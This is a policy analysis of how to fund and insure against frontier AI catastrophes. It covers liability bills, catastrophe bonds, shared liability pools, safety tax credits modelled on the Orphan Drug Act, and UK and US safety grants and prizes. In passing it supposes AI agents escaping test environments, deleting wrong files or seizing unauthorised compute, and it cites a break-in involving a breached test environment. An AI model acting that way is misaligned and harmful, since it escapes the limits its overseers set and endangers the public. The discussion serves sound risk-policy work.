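Compulsory insurance covers whatever liability the law imposes, and the law on liability for frontier AI is unsettled. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, a legal update from autumn 2026, reports that liability remains unresolved and that the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance soon.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants strict liability for developers of frontier models. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any state could adopt, would classify developing and releasing a frontier model as an abnormally dangerous activity. The common law already imposes strict liability for some such activities. The bill would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

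The bill would apply when a model causes any of four results:

- at least 100 deaths, from one event or over twelve months
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable, so victims could collect the full amount from any one of them. That developer could then recover a share from the others. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years. The bill would also override contracts that limit a developer's liability or make its customers pay for it, so OpenAI's cap of twelve months' fees would not apply to a claim under the bill.

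The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so a developer without the assets to pay damages would still have too little incentive to prevent harm unless the state added a requirement such as Trout's or Weil's.

Illinois considered the opposite approach. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The protection would cover death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, roughly the range in which the model bill would make liability strict.

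OpenAI backed SB 3444, saying that it would reduce serious risks while keeping AI available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts do not usually ask about a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous. She said it would be very hard to prove that a developer had intended a harm involving AI. Insurers would have had almost no liability for catastrophic harm to cover, because victims could rarely have won a claim for it.

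SB 3444 did not pass. On May 22, 2026, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee, the last action listed on BillTrack50 (2026). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and the governor signed it on July 6, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

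Illinois' SB 315 does not address compensation. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, but an amendment states that the law gives private citizens no new right to sue, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. CSIS reports that China's government recently announced measures to make AI cover for businesses more available and affordable.

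### Catastrophe bonds and shared liability

Daniel Reti and Weil propose that investors, who have far more capital than insurers, cover extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) sets out their plan for AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on bonds that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

The developer would set up a separate legal entity to issue the bond. Investors would pay in their money at the start, and the entity would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay investors an annual fee, called a coupon. If no catastrophe met the bond's conditions, investors would get their money back when the bond ended. If one did, the entity would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and investors would lose that amount. Victims would not depend on an insurer or the developer still being solvent, because the money would already be set aside.

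Investors in such bonds expect a return of several times the average loss. Reti and Weil assume an average loss of 2% a year and a mark-up of four to six times that figure, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. With regulation and wider demand, they think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. These estimates are speculative, since nobody knows whether the 2% assumption is close to right.

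An independent index of each developer's safety practices would raise or lower the coupon on that developer's bonds. On $100 million of bonds, the difference between a 10% and a 14% coupon is $4 million a year, so no developer would buy a $40 million safety measure to improve its index score until the market was much larger. The public disclosures needed to compile the index might be worth more than the discount.

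In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, all the others should cover the rest. Each developer would then have a reason to watch its rivals, share safety tools and agree on common standards, much as nuclear operators do because they share one another's accident costs. Friedman wrote the paper as a law student and had been a summer fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, where Weil is a senior fellow.

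Nuclear operators owe the same amount for every large reactor. Friedman would instead base each developer's share on how risky it is, using a formula that might include computing power, model size and revenue. These mostly measure scale, so a careful developer and a careless one of the same size would owe the same, which was also the problem with pricing cyber insurance by revenue. To reward care, the formula would need to include safety test results.

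### A $40 billion loss in layers

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop for AI modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which insurers, then all operators, and then possibly Congress pay for a nuclear accident. Who would pay, and how much, depends on whether the developer at fault must spend its own assets before the others contribute.

Suppose a developer's AI agents disable part of a power grid and cause $40 billion of damage, about a third of the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Under a nuclear-style scheme, the developer's private insurance would pay the first $500 million. An industry pool would then pay up to its limit of $20 billion, with five developers of equal size, including the one at fault, contributing $4 billion each. The state would pay the remaining $19.5 billion.

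Friedman's preferred rule would make the developer at fault use up its own assets first. The table assumes the other four developers could still supply the pool's $20 billion together.

| Who pays | Nuclear-style layers | Developer pays first and has $10 billion | Developer pays first and has $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developer at fault | $4 billion | $10 billion | $39.5 billion |
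| Other developers | $16 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| The state | $19.5 billion | $9.5 billion | Nothing |

The nuclear-style scheme is far more generous to the richer developer than ordinary liability. The developer would pay 10% of a loss that it could have paid in full, while taxpayers would pay nearly half. Copying the nuclear layers without changing this rule would create moral hazard in companies that currently have a lot to lose.

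One drawback of bankrupting the developer, Friedman says, is that its staff and models might pass to a less scrupulous owner. He suggests alternatives such as starting the shared payments at a fixed sum, or treating them as loans the developer must repay over time. A loan seems the better compromise, since it keeps the company in business but still makes it bear the cost.

The state could also charge for its part in advance, as the British government does for its terrorism backstop. If a loss like this had a 0.1% chance each year, the state's $19.5 billion layer would cost $19.5 million a year on average, and at 1% it would cost $195 million. Frontier developers could afford either charge, but nobody has good evidence for which probability is closer to the truth. Trout mentions prediction markets as one possible source of prices, and says they need considerable work first.

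### Pricing without past losses

The most common objection to compulsory cover is that insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had any history of satellite losses, and commercial nuclear reactors before any had melted down. They do not need a precise probability to set a price at which they are willing to offer cover. They can base the price on the computing power used in training, on safety tests and on how widely the developer deploys its models. They can also charge extra when a model is hard to assess, which would let developers lower their premiums by being more open.

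Trout adds that even a crude price is useful, because premiums that rise with the scale of a developer's operations give it some reason to release products more slowly, though not to make them safer. He also says cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. Claims took only 32.4% of American cyber premiums in 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack. That figure makes their pricing look better than it was, because some of the largest NotPetya claims, including Merck's, fell on property insurers.

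AI also changes faster than the risks insurers have learned to price. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so past claims become a poor guide to future losses within a year or two. AIUC led the report. Its contributors came from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and not all of them endorsed everything in it.

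Even so, the report recommends pooling records of AI incidents. Insurers would share their claims data, governments would require companies to disclose severe incidents, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would run a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. CSIS also recommends a similar database at NIST, and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on.

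Pooled records have improved safety before. In American medicine, the Closed Claims Project gathered malpractice claims from many insurers, and Trout and colleagues credit the practices it recommended with helping to reduce deaths sharply. Malpractice claims are frequent, though, and no AI catastrophe has happened. Insurers could learn from an incident database how often agents break out of test environments or delete the wrong files, but not how often such failures would end in a $40 billion loss. The database might still reveal a danger nobody had considered, and Trout thinks insurers cope much better once they know a danger exists.

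### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

A layered scheme needs a rule for when each layer pays, and Reti and Weil set out three options. Paying after a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Merck waited six and a half years for its insurers to settle, and victims of a grid failure could wait as long. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power, would be quick, but the event might occur without much harm. Paying when total AI losses across the industry reach a set level would avoid arguments over which developer was to blame, but it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful.

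The Hugging Face break-in might have triggered a payout from a bond tied to unauthorised access, but the damage was nowhere near the $1 billion in the model bill. Reti and Weil suggest combining these rules, so that a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court then decides who receives it.

Under strict liability, victims would still have to prove causation, which is the hardest question in many cases. If a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen, victims would have to show that the advice mattered and that the terrorist would not have got it from a textbook, though they would not have to show that the developer was careless.

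### Correlated losses

According to Trout and colleagues, three companies' models account for more than 80% of business deployments of AI, so a serious defect in one of them could cause very large correlated losses. Their report advises insurers to exclude such losses for now, which would leave customers or the developer to bear them.

Making the developer solely liable would concentrate claims on one insurance policy, as the nuclear scheme does. The model bill would do this only in part. It exempts the developer's customers from liability under the bill itself but preserves every other legal claim against them, so a victim could still sue a hospital or bank that used the AI model and recover money from its insurer too.

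Correlated losses also threaten the industry pool. A disaster bad enough to exhaust one developer's funds would probably lower every developer's share price and make investors reluctant to lend just when developers had to pay into the pool. Reti and Weil raise the same problem with their bonds, whose owners would lose money when technology shares were falling, and suggest that investors could hedge by betting against those shares. A pool could reduce the risk by collecting part of the money in advance, although developers would dislike tying up billions of dollars for an accident that may never happen.

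Trout and colleagues also estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers then withdrew AI cover, as they withdrew terrorism cover in 2001. This is a worst case, and the researchers' employers would sell much of that cover. The estimate is still a reason to design a backstop before an accident, when Congress has time to attach conditions to it.

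### Losses nobody could pay

Some harms would exceed every layer of cover. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the $20.5 billion from private insurers and the pool in the example would pay for about 0.13% of that. Weil concedes that no private fund could cover such a loss and that courts might not be working well enough to enforce a judgment.

He offers two replies. One is that courts could award punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a developer's practices nearly cause a catastrophe. The award would reflect the disaster that almost happened, so the developer would pay while it still could. But a judge would have to estimate how close the disaster had been, which is harder than the estimate insurers already struggle to make.

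He also replies that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary and extreme harm. Tighter security against model theft, stronger test environments and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both the losses that insurers pay for and the chance of something much worse. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, since it resulted from weakened safeguards and a breached test environment.

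The overlap is incomplete because an insurer has no financial interest in preventing losses above its policy limit. Suppose a developer could install an emergency shutdown system that would keep a $5 billion accident from growing into a $5 trillion one. An insurer with a $500 million policy would pay $500 million in either case, so it would have no financial reason to ask for the system, but a regulator could require it.

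## Tax credits, from orphan drugs to AI safety

A tax credit can help pay for precautions that insurers have no reason to ask for, such as an emergency shutdown system that matters only when losses exceed the policy limit. The government takes a share of the cost off the company's tax bill. The main proposals for AI safety credits are modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidises American research on drugs for rare diseases.

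### The Orphan Drug Act

Testing a new drug is expensive even when few people will take it. A company has to recover that cost from sales, so an effective drug for a rare disease can lose money. A 1962 American law raised the cost by requiring companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, reports that companies marketed only 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Orphan Drug Act. Some companies already owned promising drugs but did not develop them, because they could not patent them or because trials would have cost more than the drugs could earn.

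The Act offered a tax credit for 50% of the cost of clinical trials and seven years of market exclusivity, during which competitors could not sell the same drug for the same disease. The credit is a push subsidy, which pays for work whether or not it succeeds. Exclusivity acts as a pull subsidy, which benefits a company only if its drug is approved. A credit comes straight off the tax bill, while a deduction only reduces taxable income. Companies could also deduct the other half of their trial costs, so tax relief covered roughly 70% of the total, according to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, a review of the research.

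*Orphans in the Market*, a history of the policy, describes most companies as still reluctant to invest after 1983. The original Act required a company to show that its drug would be unprofitable, which was difficult and expensive. In 1984 Congress added a much simpler test, which counted a disease as rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans had it. A company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of the number of patients and can claim the credit once the agency designates the drug an orphan.

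In 2017 the House voted to abolish the credit, but Congress ultimately halved it to 25%, starting with costs incurred in 2018. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, reported that Congress expected the cut to save $32.5 billion over ten years. At today's 21% corporate tax rate, the credit and the deduction together cover about 41% of trial costs. Industry groups want the old rate back, and California Life Sciences, which represents drug developers, supports Cameron's Law, a bill that would restore it. Meanwhile, the rewards for success have grown because a law passed in July 2025 exempts more orphan drugs from Medicare's price negotiations, as Bloomberg Government's *Rare Disease Drugmakers Shift Plans After Win in Trump Megabill* (2025) explains.

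### What happened to clinical trials

Yin tested the effect of the Orphan Drug Act by counting new clinical trials from 1981 to 1994 for 1,023 rare diseases and for 148 diseases that were uncommon but too widespread to qualify. Trials for the rare diseases rose from 16 in 1983 to 38 in 1984, while trials for the others fell from 24 to 22. Yin estimates that the Act raised the yearly number of new trials for rare diseases by 68% over the whole period, after allowing for the change in the comparison group.

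The data cover only three years before 1984, a short period for judging the earlier trend, and trials for rare diseases had already more than doubled between 1981 and 1983. Yin therefore ran a second test on six diseases, including AIDS, that passed 200,000 patients during the study and lost their orphan status. New trials for these diseases fell by about 30% relative to similar diseases. Six diseases are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the first test.

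New trials for rare diseases nearly tripled in the first three years, but the effect then shrank by more than half. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, Yin (2008) suggests that for the rarest diseases, companies were mostly testing drugs they already had. The increase lasted longer for diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, although only nine of the 1,023 diseases were that common. Yin's explanation is that a tax credit makes a drug cheaper to develop but doesn't increase its sales, so it has less effect where sales would be small.

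The 68% reflects the effect of the Act as a whole, not the credit alone, because any disease that qualified for the credit also qualified for exclusivity. Yin left exclusivity out of the analysis because it protects a company less than a patent does, and most orphan drugs can be patented.

The 2017 cut is a better test, since it halved the credit and left exclusivity alone. Predictions beforehand differed widely. In an industry-backed analysis reported by RAPS, Ernst & Young estimated that 67 orphan drugs, a third of the total, would probably not exist without the credit. Drug developers and policy scholars interviewed for BioCentury's *Not so bad* expected the cut to make little difference, because companies could still charge high prices for orphan drugs.

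The evidence since then is thin. Yang's 2022 master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction and the Orphan Drug Pipeline*, compared 7,261 trials for rare cancers with 9,944 for common ones between 2010 and 2019. From 2017 to 2019, the yearly number of trials fell by 4% for rare cancers and by 6% for common ones. After adjusting for differences between the trials, Yang found a small fall for rare cancers relative to common ones, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.35).

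Two years is a short time to see an effect, because companies plan trials long in advance. The same law also cut the corporate tax rate, which left companies with more cash. About 44% of the rare-cancer trials had no industry funding, so the credit was probably irrelevant to most of those. But trials funded by industry alone, where a smaller credit should matter most, fell the least of any funding group. The Act probably did a lot for rare diseases, but how much of that came from the credit is unknown.

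### Splitting diseases to qualify

Companies also found ways to get the credit for drugs that did not need it. By June 2003 the FDA had designated 1,228 drugs as orphans, 496 of them for subdivisions of diseases that doctors had long recognised. Some subdivisions make medical sense, since a drug may work only in patients with a particular gene. Others may exist to get under the 200,000-patient limit, a practice Yin calls balkanization. Yin gives the example of Spheramine, which the FDA designated for late-stage Parkinson's disease, which is rare even though Parkinson's as a whole is not. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses the FDA has not approved, so a company could claim the credit for a narrow use and then sell the drug to a much larger group.

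Companies' intentions are hard to prove, so Yin looked for patterns that medical progress would not explain. After the Act, companies ran many more trials on subdivisions of diseases with 200,000 to 500,000 patients than on subdivisions of larger ones. That fits the financial motive, because a company may not advertise unapproved uses and loses more sales to this restriction when the full market is very large. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for a subdivision of a common disease several times as often as other orphan drugs with similar approved markets. The drugs for subdivisions were 32% less likely to contain a new active molecule.

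Yin estimates that at least a quarter of the trials the Act generated were balkanized. At least 10% of the total were trials that companies would have run anyway under a broader label, so the subsidy paid for no additional research. The other 15% were new trials, but for drugs whose markets were large enough without a subsidy. Up to three-quarters of the trials, then, were the kind Congress wanted.

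Orphan uses accounted for 5% of new drugs in the late 1980s and 43% in 2023, according to research by Tu described in Medical Xpress (2023). Tu blames companies for exploiting the incentives, though advances in genetics would also have raised the share. Families USA (2025), a health advocacy group critical of drug companies, puts gross profit margins on rare-disease drugs above 80%. Gross margins leave out research costs, which the Act subsidises, so the figure makes these companies appear to need less help than they do.

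### The AI proposals

Law professors Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel want to use the same approach for AI. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), they argue that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a scheme to take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. An earlier draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, also listed escalating tax penalties for companies that broke safety standards.

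Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that the orphan drug credit worked by changing how rich companies divided their money. He notes that drug companies already had plenty of capital, and he thinks AI developers do too. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but by Arbel's account the team got 1% to 2%. A credit could influence how a research director assigns the next group of engineers.

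The consumer incentive would resemble American tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel's example is a 10% credit on the price of using a certified AI model, so a business spending $1 million a year on one would save $100,000. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to seek certification. Unlike the research credit, this incentive adds to a safe developer's sales. But it would cost the government far more, because it would subsidise every certified purchase, including those that customers would have made anyway. It also needs a test for qualities such as resistance to deception, which nobody yet knows how to measure reliably. A weak test might be worse than none, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidising a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often be harmful.

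Under the repayment scheme, a developer that received $35 million in credits and then caused a $40 billion accident would have to return $35 million, far less than the damages it might owe. Repayment is more useful after a near miss or a broken promise, when there may be no victims who could sue.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, proposes a more detailed research credit in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a memo to Congress. Developers would get a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy on how it will handle dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

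### From $100 million to $140 million

In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains that the group's formula multiplies a developer's qualifying investments by 25%. His example is an imaginary developer, Matrix, with $1 billion of pre-tax income and $40 million of qualifying investments. The formula gives $10 million, which Haykel calls the "tax-exempt portion" of Matrix's income. A true credit of $10 million would cut Matrix's tax by $10 million, but exempting $10 million of income from a 21% tax would cut it by only $2.1 million.

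The formula also doesn't specify whether all of a developer's safety spending qualifies or only the increase. For a firm that raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million, the benefit could be any of four amounts.

| Spending that counts | As a true credit | As income exempt from a 21% tax |
|---|---|---|
| The full $140 million | $35 million | $7.35 million |
| The $40 million increase | $10 million | $2.1 million |

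The memo calls the incentive a credit, so the group probably intends the middle column. It is less clear whether the full $140 million counts. The rule on rising spending seems to be a condition for claiming the credit on the full amount, but Haykel says it is meant to avoid subsidising existing work, which suggests that only the increase counts.

Counting all research spending, not just the increase, would reward small increases far too generously. A firm that went from $100 million to $101 million would collect $25.25 million for $1 million of extra research. Going on to $140 million would cost another $39 million and bring in only $9.75 million more. The earlier firm, which gained $5 million from a $40 million safety measure, needed a $35 million subsidy to buy it. The credit would total $35 million if that firm raised its spending from $100 million to $140 million, but it would do better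 to add only $1 million of research.

If only increases in spending count, the credit pays 25 cents for each extra dollar. The same firm would get $10 million towards its measure and still be $25 million short. A 25% credit changes the decision only on projects whose value to the company is between 75% and 100% of their cost. Customers are likely to value such projects too. Research that protects only third parties most needs a subsidy but would often stay unfunded, much as the orphan drug credit did less for the rarest diseases.

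Another problem is that the baseline moves each year. A firm that spent $140 million again in the second year would get no credit, since its spending had not risen. A firm that alternated between $140 million and $100 million would do less research but could claim the credit every other year. Averaging several earlier years would make the baseline steadier.

AI developers can already claim the general federal research credit, which is worth up to 20% of spending above a base amount, or 14% under a simpler method, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. The credit treats safety research like any other research, so a safety credit would shift a developer's priorities only if it came on top of the general one. Americans for Responsible Innovation intends the safety credit to complement existing incentives. Companies that claim the general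 credit must either give up part of their deduction for the same research or accept a smaller credit, which leaves them with about 79% of its value. If the same rule applied to a safety credit, a $10 million credit would be worth $7.9 million.

### What counts as safety research

Congress could define eligibility for orphan drugs by the number of patients, but safety research has no equivalent measure. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight qualifying areas, including security, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy, fairness and "human-AI collaboration". The last could cover much of ordinary product design. Alignment research is also ambiguous, because training a model to do what people ask makes it both safer and easier to sell.

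Arbel acknowledges that scores on many safety tests rise as models become more capable, whether or not the developer has worked on safety. An auditor therefore could not tell from a better score which kind of research had caused it. To deal with this, the tax draft proposes starting with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify, such as staff training, tests against hostile users and work on explaining models' decisions, and refining them later, according to a review by the tax scholar Narotzki. Eyal and Arbel argue that waiting for exact measures would only favour research on capabilities. That is a fair reason to start, but broad categories are also the easiest to exploit.

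The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the group's credit and could consult the standards agency NIST and the Federal Trade Commission. Tax officials can check that a developer spent $40 million on computing and salaries, but they are much less able to judge whether the work addressed a real danger. Arbel's summary of the draft suggests relying on detailed documentation, the IRS's experience with research claims, and benchmarks as they emerge. Under the orphan drug system, the FDA reviews the science before a company claims any credit, and NIST or a similar body could approve safety projects in advance in the same way. Approval would have to be quick, because a model could be replaced during a review lasting several months.

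Arbel responds to the worry that companies would pass off capability research as safety work. He argues that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational, especially since being found out would damage their reputations.

His reply deals with companies that would change their research to get the money, but a company can also relabel its existing research, which costs almost nothing. Suppose a developer classifies $100 million of its work as safety research and then moves $40 million of existing product testing into that category. Its reported safety spending rises to $140 million and it claims the credit, though it has done nothing new. The rule on rising spending doesn't catch this unless an auditor also reclassifies the previous year's work. Yin's 10% measures the same behaviour in an industry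 with a clear threshold and an expert agency checking applications, so relabelling could easily be more common under a safety credit.

Yin suggests charging companies a fee when an orphan drug's sales for unapproved uses pass a set level. The AI equivalent would be to reclaim the credit when subsidised research later improves a product, but that would punish developers for applying safety research to the models people use. A higher rate for a short list of work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous biological knowledge, would probably waste less money than a single rate for eight broad areas.

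### Developers without taxable profit

A credit against tax offers little immediate benefit to a company that owes no tax. Orphan drug developers can carry unused credits forward to later years, but the delay reduces their value. If a developer expects its first taxable profit in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, a $10 million credit is worth about $6.2 million today. If the company fails before then, the credit is worth nothing.

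Even a developer with large revenues may owe no tax, because the July 2025 law lets companies deduct domestic research costs immediately instead of over five years. Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable, meaning the government would pay it in cash, or that companies could transfer or sell it. A refundable credit would reach every developer, but it would make false claims more tempting, because an unprofitable company could get millions in cash for mislabelled research instead of a tax reduction with no immediate value.

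### Publication and spillovers

Requiring developers to publish their safety research in return for a tax credit would benefit the public by spreading it to competitors, but it would not help developers recover their costs. Suppose a new method of catching deceptive models costs $40 million to develop and would earn its inventor $32 million if rivals could not copy it. A $10 million credit would turn an $8 million loss into a $2 million gain. If publication cuts the inventor's earnings to $20 million, the project loses $10 million even with the credit. Keeping the method secret would mean giving up the credit and losing $8 million, so the developer drops the project.

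The Orphan Drug Act dealt with this problem in the opposite way, by keeping competitors out for seven years. The AI proposals copy its tax credit but not its exclusivity. Arbel admits that tax incentives do not fully solve the problem and suggests patents on safety methods that holders must license to everyone at modest rates. Inventors would then earn something from their rivals, but it would be hard to prove that a rival had used a patented method to train its own secret model.

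Many developers already publish safety research, so the publication condition requires nothing new of them, and they would get the credit partly for papers they would have written anyway. The condition is more valuable as a check on relabelling, because outside researchers could read the results and judge whether they had anything to do with safety. The plan allows companies to withhold details for security reasons, which is sensible for work on topics such as biological weapons. Someone in government would then have to read the full version, or companies could use the exception to hide their weakest claims.

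### In Congress

In March 2025 Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation would ask Republicans to put its credit into that year's reconciliation package, a large tax and spending bill. Axios thought lawmakers would accept a financial incentive more readily than regulation, which Republicans had almost no interest in. The bill became law in July 2025 with the faster deduction for all kinds of research, but apparently without the safety credit.

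Arbel was still presenting the credit as a proposal in April 2026. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether the United States or Britain will enact tax incentives before 2029 for companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit.

Members of Congress have shown more interest in tax credits for training workers. The AI Workforce Training Act would give employers a credit for 30% of the cost of teaching staff about AI, up to $2,500 per employee, according to Quiver Quantitative, a site that tracks legislation. A list of federal AI bills by the American Action Forum, a think tank, includes a 50% credit for cybersecurity training. Neither credit would fund research on making models safer. A separate House bill, H.R. 6402, would fund that research through grants. Its last action was referral to a committee in December 2025, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

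## Public grants and prizes for safety research

Grants and prizes let a government choose the research problem and pay anyone who can work on it. With a tax credit, the company chooses the research, and the credit doesn't help a university mathematician. A grant is a push subsidy, like the orphan drug credit, and a prize is a pull subsidy, like the seven years of exclusivity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most powerful models, gives grants through its Alignment Project. The American defence research agency DARPA offered prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025.

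### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. AISI launched the Alignment Project to fund this research in July 2025, with just over £15 million. The total had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced the first 60 grants, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

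AISI names the funders but has not said how much of the £27 million came from governments and how much from companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21%. At the launch, CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, said that Canada would contribute up to $1 million and Amazon up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If those credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon may have supplied nearly two-fifths of it. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropies also contributed.

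Applicants first wrote at most 1,200 words: 500 on the problem and the method, 500 on what the project would deliver, and 200 on the budget. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions. AISI's researchers judged them on five criteria, all of which an application had to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability to deliver, and "actionability", meaning that somebody could use the results. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed only one week between the deadline and the shortlist, which is little time to read up to a million words.

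AISI shortlisted 101 applicants and gave each a "research sponsor", one of its own researchers, who helped improve the proposal over about a month. An independent panel then assessed the final proposals. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors stayed off this panel to avoid "advocacy bias". Sponsors did review the short first applications, though, and that stage eliminated most applicants on the least information. About one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, and six in ten of those won a grant.

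The coalition pays grantees monthly in arrears, once they have reported on agreed milestones, and can ask for part of the money back if a project is never finished. Acceptable deliverables include papers, code and experiments. These rules make it hard to take the money and do nothing, but a team can meet every milestone without making any AI system safer.

AISI describes three of the projects in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives should apply to AI systems, including what a system should remember about its users. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. This would make it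 easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

The project's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, lists no results, which is unsurprising for grants announced in February that may run for up to two years. The British science ministry, DSIT, promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI now says on the website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other academic grants.

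### Safeguarded AI and American spending

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious British research, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checked those guarantees.

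AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected, which upset the plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann explains that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to tools that any AI agent could use to write and check proofs. She also thinks international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of trials in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. A grant programme can change course like this when its assumptions fail, but an agency that has published the rules of a contest would find it harder, because teams have already spent money trying to win under them.

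The closest American figure is the $29.5 million in total prizes that DARPA (2024) planned for the AI Cyber Challenge. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. But DARPA's contest is over, and its aim was to secure ordinary software with AI, not to make AI models safe. Over their whole lives, the three programmes total about $145 million, which is less than 0.05% of the $310 billion a year that the United States would be justified in spending in most of the cases Jones considered.

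Britain has since promised AISI another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Some of that money could go to outside researchers.

### How DARPA scored the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA asked teams to build "cyber reasoning systems", which find and repair flaws in software without human help. Forty-two teams competed in the semifinal in August 2024, and seven reached the final a year later. The organisers planted 63 flaws, mostly modelled on real past ones, in widely used open-source programs. The finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours, during which their builders had no access to them.

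Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study that draws on the organisers' records and the teams' code, set out the points.

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail, which proves the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a scanning tool's bug report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
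| A bundle linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Late submissions earned half as much as immediate ones. Wrong answers also reduced a system's score, by very little at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%. The organisers tested each patch against every team's failing inputs, so a patch that blocked only its author's input would not pass.

Team Atlanta, which included Georgia Tech and Samsung Research, won $4 million with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, won $3 million with 219.4 points, and the security company Theori won $1.5 million with 210.7. Theori scored more than Trail of Bits before penalties but lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, which reduced its prize by $1.5 million.

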